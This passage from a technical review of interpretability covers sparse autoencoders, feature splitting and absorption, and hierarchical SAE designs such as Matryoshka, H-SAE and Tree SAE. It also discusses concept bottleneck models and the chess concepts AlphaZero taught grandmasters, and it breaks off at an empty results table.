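The whole model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts the concepts from the input and $f$ predicts the answer from those concepts. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct the score for that concept and see how the answer changes. The drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data.

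The loss in accuracy varied by task and training method. On photographs of 200 bird species, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. With both stages trained together, accuracy was about 80%, two to three percentage points below an ordinary model. With the stages trained separately, the loss was six or seven points. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck model's errors were slightly smaller than the ordinary model's. That makes sense, because radiologists define the severity grade largely by bone spurs and joint space. An expert vocabulary reduces accuracy little when experts also defined the answer in its terms, so the knee result is weaker evidence about tasks where they didn't.

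Even a small loss can be misleading. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry information about more than the named concept. An image might score 0.83 for "bone spur" rather than 0.79 because of something else in it, and the second stage can learn to use that difference.

*PLM-eXplain* compromises by splitting each of a protein model's representations into known attributes that researchers specified by hand and a remainder that holds everything else. Accuracy on three classification tasks stayed high, but the classifier could also use the remainder, so this doesn't show that the experts' attributes were enough. A strict bottleneck has no remainder, so it can't contain units that experts didn't specify, and most units in an SAE trained on a protein model are of that kind.

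### Units that match nothing

When a unit matches nothing in the experts' database, the unit may be noise, the database may be missing an entry, or the unit may represent something that biologists haven't described.

The units that match Swiss-Prot poorly are unlikely to all be noise. Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 units and then predict how strongly each would fire on proteins it hadn't seen. The median correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.72, and units that matched Swiss-Prot poorly did almost as well as the others. One of these poorly matched units fires on a spiral structure that has no Swiss-Prot annotation and occurs in proteins with many different functions. However, the language model had database information about each new protein, so it could have predicted well by recognising the right protein families, even if it had wrongly described what the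 unit responds to within them.

Gaps in the databases are common. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional motifs in the proteins of plants, animals and fungi had only about 350 entries in 2025. Simon and Zou followed up a few apparent false positives. One unit fires on a particular amino acid in Nudix boxes, and all but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro did list a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another unit led them to a protein-cutting domain that was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in InterPro.

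These are real omissions, and they are the clearest cases of a unit leading to a checkable annotation. But another database already had both entries, so they aren't discoveries, and Simon and Zou don't report that Swiss-Prot changed its own. Reviewers on the preprint comment site PREreview said that BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, could probably have supplied such labels. A third unit suggested binding sites that were not confirmed in any database, and Simon and Zou say these still need validation.

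Nobody knows how often an apparent false positive is a missing entry, but Lindsey and colleagues provide a rough idea for prophages. They reviewed by hand 305 regions that at least two of the models they tested had flagged but that were absent from the reference annotations. They classed 22 (7%) as likely prophages and another 92 as possible ones. The remaining 191 had weak or no signs of a virus, or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. They argue that most of the flagged regions are real mobile elements that resemble prophages, but they assigned only 47 to that group. The flags came from classifiers, not from SAE units alone, so the rate for units could differ. Still, these results are a good reason to check an unmatched unit before calling it a discovery.

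The evidence for new findings is thinner. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports units linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some fire on features biologists already knew to be stabilising, and others on amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The paper calls the latter candidates. Adams and colleagues found a unit that fires mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine and helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane. They can't say why it helps, so the unit has no expert name yet. It could reflect a bias in the data, a flaw in the SAE or ESM-2, or a mechanism that biologists have yet to find, and only an experiment could show which.

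## The case for the model's own categories and the evidence from feature splitting

A unit with no expert name, such as the one that fires on long runs of alanine, is a problem only if the aim is to match existing names. Researchers could instead describe the model's own divisions, and people could learn new concepts where no word fits. "Elsewhere" units are a small example, since their pattern had no name before, but people can recognise it in a new photograph after a one-sentence explanation.

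The argument for matching units to the model's own categories is accuracy. If a model groups dolphins with tuna, labels from everyday speech or taxonomy will misdescribe it, and anyone who relies on them will predict its behaviour wrongly. But this approach only works if the model has definite categories. If the units change whenever researchers widen the dictionary, it isn't clear what "the model's own categories" refers to.

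### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a communication problem. They propose coining new words, or neologisms, for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. They argue that a good neologism is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. Their argument is close to Rosch's case for the basic level, except that the category needn't have a name yet.

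As a demonstration, they add a new word to a language model and train only that word's representation. One such word controls the length of the model's responses, and another makes them more varied. In both cases the model learns a word for a concept people already had, so the examples don't show whether people can learn a new concept from a model.

The proposal is also impractical for a whole SAE, which can have 32,000 units, because few people would learn even a hundred new words to understand one model. It is more realistic for a handful of concepts that matter for a particular purpose.

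### AlphaZero's chess concepts

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that strong players might lack, and then tried to teach them:

1. They searched for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated its preferred lines of play from inferior ones it had considered.
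2. They kept a direction only if they could teach it to a weaker version of the program using example positions.
3. They dropped directions that were already well represented in human games.
4. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions.

All four grandmasters improved, which is striking because few people know more about chess. However, all four received the teaching, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and practice with this kind of puzzle may explain some of the gain. The researchers had also already removed concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, so the study doesn't measure what share of a model's concepts people could learn.

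The method also avoids the question of level. Schut and colleagues looked for a few useful directions rather than trying to divide all of AlphaZero's activity into units. People can therefore learn a concept from a model without knowing whether it has one correct list of concepts.

### Dimensions that vision models share

A new word would be more useful if it applied to many models. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 vision models and gave each dimension a universality score, which is near 0 if the dimension matches other models' dimensions no better than chance and 1 if every model has it exactly. The highest score was 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on the same model typically agree only to about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of what the method could detect.

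This convergence doesn't seem to come from a particular design. Architecture, number of parameters and accuracy on ImageNet had no reliable effect on how universal a model's dimensions were. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum on universality. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted neural activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (a correlation of 0.74 across models). When researchers retrained nine models on human similarity judgements, the dimensions of eight became more universal.

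The dimensions that vision models share are mostly ones that raters found meaningful. Dimensions that would need new words are mostly specific to particular models, so the overlap between models only partly supports the case for new words.

The results also don't show which level of human concepts a model's units should match. Mahner and colleagues set the number of divisions themselves by choosing 50 dimensions per model, though their main findings held with anywhere from 10 to 200. They also note that their method can't recover features that encode a concept at several levels of abstraction.

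### Feature splitting

Researchers can test more directly whether a model has definite divisions by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different widths on the same activations. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a small language model and described what they called feature splitting. One of their examples, which Leask and colleagues also discuss, involves base64, a way of writing computer data using letters, digits and a few symbols. A narrow SAE had one unit for base64 text, while a wider one had separate units for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

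Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a wide enough dictionary might reach a set of "true features". On that view, widening a dictionary reveals finer distinctions that the model already makes. Alternatively, a wider dictionary may split a category because it has more units to use and splitting lowers the training loss, whether or not the model makes the same division.

Shi and colleagues describe a test by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues that separates these explanations. The data came from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, with no smaller groups inside either cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed units still had a lower combined loss than the best two-unit dictionary for every sparsity weight up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small's representation of the order of two names in a sentence, a property with only two values, was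 split across at least ten units. Each unit fired on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common.

Splits are often easier to interpret than this. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, *A is for Absorption* reports separate units for words starting with a capital L and with a lowercase l. To detect splits, the researchers trained a classifier on the best single unit for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split if adding a unit raised F1 by more than 0.03. They found more splits in SAEs with fewer active units per input. They don't consider this kind of splitting a fault, since either the single unit or the pair may be more useful, depending on the task.

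### How absorption lowers the penalty

Feature absorption is harder to spot. A general unit seems to detect a whole category but fails to fire on some members, because a more specific unit fires on them instead.

Suppose 30% of pictures show a bird that isn't a robin, 10% show a robin, and 60% show no bird. The activation is the *bird* direction for an ordinary bird and the sum of the *bird* and *robin* directions for a robin. Both directions have length one and are at right angles. These are the activations of two units before and after absorption:

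| Picture | Probability | Separate units | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bird | 0.6 | none | none |
| Other bird | 0.3 | bird: 1 | bird: 1 |
| Robin | 0.1 | bird: 1, robin: 1 | robin: $\sqrt{2}$ |

With absorption, the robin unit's direction points halfway between *bird* and *robin*, so it can reconstruct a robin's activation alone. The bird unit's encoder has to subtract *robin* from *bird*, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$ on robins and still gives 1 on other birds. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the average penalties on the sum of activations are

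$$\text{separate: } 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5, \qquad \text{absorbed: } 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.441$$

If the penalty is on the number of active units instead, it is still 0.5 with separate units, and it is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$ with absorption. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the bird unit worse at detecting birds. The unit still has a precision of 1 for "bird", so someone who looked only at the pictures that activate it would see nothing wrong, but its recall falls to 0.75 and its F1 to 0.86.

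An SAE can also get there gradually. If the robin unit takes over a share $\delta$ of the bird direction, the activations on a robin add up to

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Every small step towards absorption lowers the penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove this and show that TopK SAEs have a similar incentive, because full absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another unit.

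*A is for Absorption* found the same pattern in small simulations, though it was less clean with more realistic data. When the general feature varied in strength, its unit fired weakly alongside the specific unit or not at all. When the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the general unit's activation fell from 1 to about 0.67 in cases where both features were present.

### Absorption in language models

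The main evidence from real models concerns spelling. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a unit detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on the word "short". Another unit fires on "short" in its various forms. This second unit's direction is only slightly aligned with the direction of a classifier trained to detect an initial S. But it fires about five times as strongly as the S unit normally does, so the two units contribute similar amounts of "starts with S".

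The researchers then tested whether the model uses this contribution. Turning off the "short" unit greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction, turning off the unit had little effect. The model evidently still represents "short" as a word that starts with S, although the SAE's S unit does not activate.

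To measure how common this is, they looked at words whose first letter the classifier got right but on which all the SAE's units for that letter failed to fire. A word counted as absorbed if one other unit, pointing at least slightly in the classifier's direction, clearly had the largest effect on the model's spelling. The absorption rate is

$$\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the classifier gets right}}$$

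Every language-model SAE tested showed some absorption, including hundreds for Gemma and smaller sets for two other models. Average absorption rates for Gemma reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. In a later benchmark that Shi and colleagues discuss, widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 units improved reconstruction in every design and worsened absorption in all but one.

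The researchers think their rates are too low, because they don't count cases in which several units together take over from the general unit or the general unit fires weakly. But they set the thresholds by hand and report no estimate of false positives. The measurement covers only first letters, and it stops working in the later layers, where the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text. The results are good evidence that absorption happens, but a rate of 0.35 for first letters doesn't mean that a bird unit would miss 35% of birds.

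### Stitching dictionaries together

If the model had one correct list of units, a narrow SAE might find some of them and a wide SAE might find more. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by moving units between SAEs, a method they call stitching. Eight of their SAEs were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 units.

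The researchers took each unit in a larger SAE and found the most similar direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the unit as novel, and otherwise as a reconstruction unit. Adding a novel unit to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the unit carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Adding a reconstruction unit usually made reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice, so the new unit had to replace the similar ones instead. The researchers could turn a 768-unit SAE into one with 12,288 units by adding the novel units and then swapping groups of similar ones, and reconstruction improved on average at each step.

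Small SAEs are incomplete, and larger ones add new units as well as dividing existing ones. Shi and colleagues found that adding all the novel units reduced the squared error by about 10%. They also note that the similarities vary continuously, so the line between novel and reconstruction units depends partly on the threshold. Some reconstruction units resembled several units in the smaller SAE, which fits feature composition rather than splitting.

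Individual units are more stable when the width stays the same. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 units from different random starting points, and 94% of the units in one had a close match in the other. This gives some support to the idea of definite divisions, but only relative to a chosen width. Shi and colleagues review other work showing that units that don't recur tend to lie in small subspaces that do. In those cases, the group of units may correspond to something definite in the model even if no single unit does.

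### The pieces in a meta-SAE

Meta-SAEs split the Einstein unit into pieces such as science and famous people, which is evidence that the units of a wide SAE can be divided. But the pieces may not be more basic than the unit. Leask and colleagues found that they resemble the units of a smaller SAE, which are broad because a small SAE has room for only a few. "Famous people" is a more general category than Einstein, but the model need not build its representation of Einstein from it.

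Broad categories can also be decomposed into narrow ones. Suppose each dog breed's direction is the sum of a common *dog* direction and a component of its own, where the common direction and the components all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The average of 25 breeds then points nearly along *dog*, with a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/25} \approx 0.98$. One could therefore describe *dog* as a combination of beagle, poodle and 23 other breeds, or *beagle* as a combination of dog and one more component. A meta-SAE gives the second description because it uses fewer pieces. That makes it convenient, but it doesn't show which category the model computes first or relies on. A meta-SAE is also an SAE whose width someone has to choose, so its own units could split if it were wider.

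### When splitting is optimal

The derivation of absorption compared two particular solutions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the properties that any optimal dictionary must have under the standard objective, whatever the data. One result is that an optimal dictionary can't contain a unit that fires only when another unit is firing.

This follows from the rule that activations can't be negative. Suppose a robin unit fires only when the bird unit does. Rotating the robin unit's direction slightly towards *bird* and lowering the bird unit's activation on robins to compensate always reduces the penalty. If the robin unit sometimes fired without the bird unit, the same change would require a negative bird activation in those cases. Units can therefore remain separate for independent properties but not for a parent category and its child.

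Splitting and absorption both make the units mutually exclusive. With splitting, units for robins, gulls and other kinds replace the bird unit. With absorption, the bird unit remains but covers only the birds that have no unit of their own. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 Small on the kind of text it was trained on, and found no pair of units that broke the rule among 3,700 of the more active ones. On French, German and code, some pairs did break it. For example, a unit for stray spaces in prose fired on all indentation in code, including whenever another unit fired on nested indentation. The theory covers an idealised dictionary that finds the best activations for each input, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so it can't be used to predict exactly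 what a trained SAE will learn. But it means that the absence of parent and child units in an SAE is no evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy.

Splitting also has no natural end point. As with the red-bird-breast unit, a single unit pointing straight at an activation always has a lower penalty than several that reconstruct it together. With no limit on the SAE's width, the best solution can therefore give each training activation its own unit. The exceptions are activations that lie on the same ray from a common starting point and differ only in strength, which can share a unit, and activations close to the starting point, which may need none.

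Features that fill more than one dimension have the same problem. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that, for such a feature, a dictionary that has one unit per dimension and fills its spare places with duplicates is not a local optimum. If a model represents hue as a point on a circle of radius one, four units at right angles can reconstruct every hue with an average penalty of $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. The average falls to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced units and to 1.01 with 16. The model in this example has no boundaries between colours, even though the narrower units might look like newly discovered colour categories.

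### HiPACE's threshold

A wide SAE could also do the opposite and keep a general unit in place of the specific ones. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this is more efficient. They call this absorption too, although here the general unit replaces the specific ones.

Take the family of fruit. The parent direction is $v$, and each child's direction is $v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is what makes that fruit different from the others and $\alpha$ is the size of the difference. All the $v$ and $r_i$ are at right angles and have length one. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their $k$ directions. With $\lambda$ now the price of each active unit, there are two options:

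- **Child units** reconstruct the activation perfectly but use $k$ units, so the cost is $\lambda k$.
- **A parent unit** uses one unit but loses each child's distinctive part, so the cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$.

The two are equal when

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

Above this value, the parent unit gives a lower loss. For three fruits with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. The threshold rises when the fruits differ more, and falls towards $\alpha^2$ as more fruits are present.

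When only one child is present, there is no threshold, because both options use one unit and the parent makes an error. A patch of a photograph usually shows only one animal, so if the dictionary has room for every species, a general bird unit has no advantage under the formula for such patches.

The formula also leaves out a third option, a single unit for the exact combination of apple, banana and pear. That unit would incur a penalty of only $\lambda$ and make no error, so it would always beat the other two options. Ten fruits have 120 combinations of three, so a narrow dictionary can't cover them all, but a wide one could cover the common ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues do consider mixtures of a parent unit and units for what is distinctive about each child, and show that no such mixture beats both options.

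The formula agreed with their exact check on synthetic data to within 15% in all 30 settings, but the check compared the same two costs they had used to derive the formula. When they trained SAEs on such data, the results came close to the formula's prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

The results from a real model are weaker. The researchers preregistered a test on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using 50 word families such as fruit. They predicted a correlation of -0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They traced this to the number of children in each family and developed another measure, which compares how closely the SAE's directions match the parent and the children. They settled on this measure before testing it on new families. After controlling for family size, it correlated with the estimated threshold at -0.605 in one layer and -0.914 in another. With family size controlled, the threshold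 depends mainly on how different the children are, so the result supports the general idea more than the exact formula.

They also added the parent and child directions to the model's activations, to see whether each made words for the parent category more likely. The median effect was the same for both. This suggests that the family of directions affects the model's output, but it is no evidence that the model treats the parent as a separate level.

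### Choosing a width by description length

Wide dictionaries split and absorb features, while very narrow ones merge features that often occur together, so a principled way to choose the width would help. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) propose using description length. This is the number of bits needed to send someone a model's activations by sending the values of the active units and the decoder that turns them back into activations. By this measure, the best SAE has the shortest description that keeps the error below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$.

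In their example with handwritten digits, units for sizeable line segments did better than units for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. So this criterion can favour a middle level, whereas the sparsity penalty alone would favour ever narrower units.

The coloured shapes from the case for attributes show the difference. With ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common, naming the colour and the shape takes $2 \log_2 10 \approx 6.6$ bits, and naming one of the 100 combinations takes $\log_2 100$, which is the same. Combinations therefore lose the advantage they had under the sparsity penalty if the penalty is instead the number of bits needed to identify the units. The decoder for attributes is also shorter, because it has fewer directions.

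The answer still depends on the choice of code. In the bird example, the three outcomes are no bird, a robin and another bird. If the code treats the two units as independent, separate units take about 1.44 bits per picture and absorption takes 1.35, so absorption is still shorter. If the code specifies whether the bird is a robin only when there is a bird, separate units take 1.30 bits, the minimum for any code for these outcomes. Absorption can match that with an equally good code. Description length therefore removes the incentive for absorption only if the code uses the hierarchy, and even then the two options are tied.

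The error limit also affects the level. In the earlier example with robins, crows, beagles and poodles, an allowed error of 10% would select *bird* and *dog*, and a stricter limit would select the four kinds. Description length is a better criterion than sparsity alone, but it requires choosing an error limit and a code instead of a width. Those choices have to depend on what the description is for.

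### Whether the levels are in the model

Feature splitting is mainly a product of the training objective. It happens even in data that has no finer categories, and under the standard objective, widening the dictionary can keep lowering the penalty until there is a unit for almost every activation. The order in which units appear as researchers widen an SAE therefore does not show the levels of concepts in the model.

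The way a unit splits can still be informative. Separate units for capital and lowercase L show that the model's activations differ between the two, but not that the model uses the difference or treats letter case as a level below the letter. To establish that, researchers would have to change each unit separately and find distinct effects on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues found no study that does this for the scattered units in GPT-2 Small.

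The clearest mismatch between a model and its SAE is in the "short" experiment, where the model used the general property of starting with S on that word, but the SAE's unit for the property did not activate. The model therefore seems to have had a more general category than the SAE's units suggested, which gives some support to the idea that models have their own categories. But the researchers found this category with a classifier trained on first letters, which people had chosen in advance.

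## The case for several linked levels

In the "short" experiment, the model represented both a particular word and the general fact that it starts with S, so a list of units with only one of these would be incomplete. Similarly, a model may represent *animal*, *bird* and *robin* at once. Researchers could then keep a unit for each and record how they are linked, instead of choosing a level.

Linked levels would let someone exploring a model start from a few general units and look only at the more specific ones beneath them, instead of scrolling through 32,000 units in no particular order. They would also let someone change how the model treats birds by adjusting one unit instead of one for every species. Some models also seem to store categories in linked levels. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on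 a finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that, in language models, the direction for *corgi* is the sum of a direction for *dog* and a component for what sets corgis apart from other dogs.

An ordinary SAE is unlikely to produce such a set of units. Dorrell's result implies that an optimal dictionary under the standard objective can't contain a robin unit that fires only when the bird unit does. Researchers who want linked levels therefore have to change the training objective, the SAE's structure, or both.

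### Nested dictionaries

The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the units in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. The units before each cut-off have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

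Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ units. Some versions add a sparsity penalty for each cut-off.

The earlier example, in which 10% of pictures show a robin and 30% another bird, shows why a general unit survives. Suppose the first cut-off comes after one unit, *bird*, and the second after two, *bird* and *robin*. If the bird unit fires on robins, it misses only the robin component at the first cut-off, for an average squared error of $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. If the robin unit has absorbed those cases, the bird unit doesn't fire on them and misses both components, for an average error of $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. With both units available, the reconstruction is perfect either way. Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty, by about $0.159\lambda$ over the two cut-offs, so it now reduces the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above roughly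 0.63, whereas under the standard objective it did so for any $\lambda$ above zero.

Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 units and cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an average of 40 active units per token, its absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It also needed an average of one unit per letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 units had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 units, the equivalent unit no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own unit. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units had separate units for Lily and Sue, as well as a general unit for female names that still fired on both.

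The drawbacks were small. The Matryoshka SAE captured 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

However, the early groups are narrow dictionaries. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few units for two related features, it mixes some of one into the unit for the other, which the paper calls hedging. With one unit and the proportions in the robin example, the error is lowest when the unit points along *bird* and about 0.3 times as far along *robin*. That lowers the average error from 0.1 to about 0.07, but the bird unit then responds more strongly to robins than to other birds. The paper concludes that Matryoshka SAEs exchange absorption for hedging. Changing how much each cut-off counts in the loss gave a better balance between the two problems but eliminated neither.

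A nested dictionary also doesn't link its units. It puts general units first and specific ones later, but it doesn't record that *robin* belongs under *bird*. Someone also has to choose its cut-offs. When researchers set the group sizes to match the ranks of the iNaturalist taxonomy, the units lined up with those ranks only loosely.

### Nested sparsity

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the sets of active units instead of the dictionary. For each input, the SAE reconstructs the activation from its strongest unit, then from its strongest two, four, eight and so on, and is trained on the sum of the errors. Every unit in the dictionary is available at each step. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that the small sets will capture broad concepts and the larger ones will add detail.

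This protects general units less than a nested dictionary does. If only one unit can be active, a dedicated robin unit still reconstructs a robin better than *bird* does, so the smallest sets favour specific units whenever the dictionary has room for them. The larger sets, however, have places to spare, so the SAE can activate *bird* alongside *robin* without giving anything up. The design therefore removes much of the pressure to drop general units, but doesn't force the SAE to have them.

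In tests on CLIP, the version that gives more weight to small sets left only 0.7% of the variance unexplained, but about 17% of its 6,144 units were active. That is roughly 1,050 per image, far too many to read. In a later comparison that kept only the 64 strongest, it left 11.2% unexplained, about the same as an ordinary TopK SAE.

The evidence that these units form a hierarchy was indirect. Zaigrajew and colleagues showed that their SAE's reconstruction kept improving as they added units in order of strength, whereas a TopK SAE's levelled off soon after the number of units it was trained with. This shows that their SAE works well at many levels of sparsity, but not that strong units are more general than weak ones. On a photograph of a robin, *robin* could well be stronger than *animal*.

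### H-SAE

Muchane and colleagues build the links into the SAE. Their H-SAE has a top layer of general units, each with a small SAE of its own containing 16 or 64 more specific units. It works like this:

1. The top layer scores its general units and keeps the strongest 32.
2. For each of these, the small SAE attached to it processes the activation and picks its single strongest unit.
3. The reconstruction adds up the general units' directions and the specific units' directions.

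A corgi unit under *dog* can therefore fire only when *dog* does, and its direction has to add only what *dog* leaves out. With this rule alone, *dog* could become a switch that turns on its small SAE but has no meaning of its own. To prevent this, training also penalises the error left when the top layer reconstructs the activation by itself, at a tenth of the weight.

On Gemma 2 2B, H-SAE had less absorption than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations better. It also had fewer duplicate units for the same thing in different languages. Among the eight strongest units for an English sentence and the eight for its French translation, 8.4 of the 16 were unshared on average, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. Some of its families of units are easy to follow, such as one for marriage with more specific units for engagement and divorce.

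H-SAE reconstructs better than the ordinary SAE, but it can also use more active units, up to 64 instead of 32, because each of its 32 general units can add a specific one. When other researchers later gave both types 64 active units on image models, H-SAE left slightly more variance unexplained than a TopK SAE on CLIP (11.5% against 11.0%) and clearly more on DINOv2 (26.5% against 20.3%).

A later variant in *Digging Deeper* (2026) allows several specific units to fire under each general one, which would suit a photograph of a corgi and a poodle.

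### Tree SAE

Tree SAE combines gating like H-SAE's with a loss like that of nested dictionaries, which requires each layer, together with the layers above it, to reconstruct the activation. The tree can have more than two layers, and its structure changes during training. When a child has not fired for a long time, the method moves it to a parent whose cases the SAE still reconstructs badly.

The paper's more important contribution may be its criticism of the usual test for links, which checks whether the parent unit fires whenever the child does. Cao and colleagues found that a unit for time words, such as "today" and "morning", passed this test as the parent of a unit for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired weakly on those words. Another unit had no meaning that anyone could identify, but it passed as the parent of many others because it fired on 20% of all tokens.

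They therefore add a second condition. Let $d_c^*$ be the direction of a classifier trained to detect the cases where the child fires, and let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the decoder directions of the parent and the child. The score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\big)$$

so both units have to point towards the child's concept. In the robin example, $d_c^*$ points halfway between *bird* and *robin*, so a bird unit and a robin unit both score about 0.71. A time unit at right angles to *Republican* would score 0, however often the two fired together.

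On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAE had substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs. This was expected because the gating and the loss encourage these two properties, but it also held when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and searched for pairs by another method. Tree SAE matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Its main drawback is that many of its units never fire. Some of its pairs also still fail the second condition.

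### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, keep the dictionary flat and change how the SAE selects units. Their MP-SAE selects the unit that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, then repeats the process on what remains. If it selects *bird* first for a robin, what remains is the *robin* component, which is at right angles to *bird*.

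In a test on synthetic data with 11 general concepts, three of which had three specific concepts each, ordinary SAEs absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but distorted the similarities between siblings, the specific concepts under the same general one. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities, as long as siblings were not too similar.

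Results on real models were less encouraging. MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than any other design, but Cao and colleagues found more absorption and splitting in it than in an ordinary TopK SAE. The method has no rule that it must select *bird* first. If the dictionary contains a unit pointing halfway between *bird* and *robin*, that unit matches a robin better than either *bird* or *robin* does, and it represents the robin in one step.

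### Requirements for a meaningful hierarchy

Each group judged its own design by different tests and often relied on a few appealing examples. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements and a way to measure each without human labels. Here they are for a bird unit with a robin unit beneath it:

| Requirement | What it means | Measure |
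|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each unit stands for something people can understand | Average similarity of the images on which a unit fires, weighted by activation |
| Abstractness | *Robin* is more specific than *bird* | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | *Robin*, *gull* and the other children belong together | Average similarity between the children's top images |
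| Implication | If *robin* fires, so does *bird* | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Dominance | *Bird* usually fires at least as strongly as *robin* | How often the parent is at least as strong when both fire |
| Refinement | If *bird* fires, some kind of bird usually fires too | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Correlation | Stronger evidence for *robin* goes with stronger evidence for *bird* | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest active child |

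Dominance is only meant to hold on average. A model can reasonably assign higher confidence to "racket" than to "tennis", since the racket might be for squash.

They trained six types of SAE on image activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that processes both text and images. The six were TopK, both Matryoshka designs, H-SAE, MP-SAE and EWG-SAE, which penalises activity more heavily in some groups of units than in others. They didn't test Tree SAE. They used one summary activation per image for CLIP and DINOv2, and patch activations for Gemma.

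Only H-SAE has explicit links, so for the others Grandien and colleagues used a method from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026). It makes *bird* a parent of *robin* if at least a set share of the *robin* unit's total activation, here 90%, falls on inputs where *bird* is also active. For example, if *robin* fires on three images with strengths of 5, 4 and 1, and *bird* is active on the first two, the share is 9 out of 10, which is just enough for a link. Grandien and colleagues then removed very small families and any unit with more than about 300 children, which would exclude many of the meaningless parents that Cao and colleagues described.

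### Mostly two levels

These are the averages over three training runs on CLIP, with 64 active units per image:

| SAE type | Variance not reconstructed | Units in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Units at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
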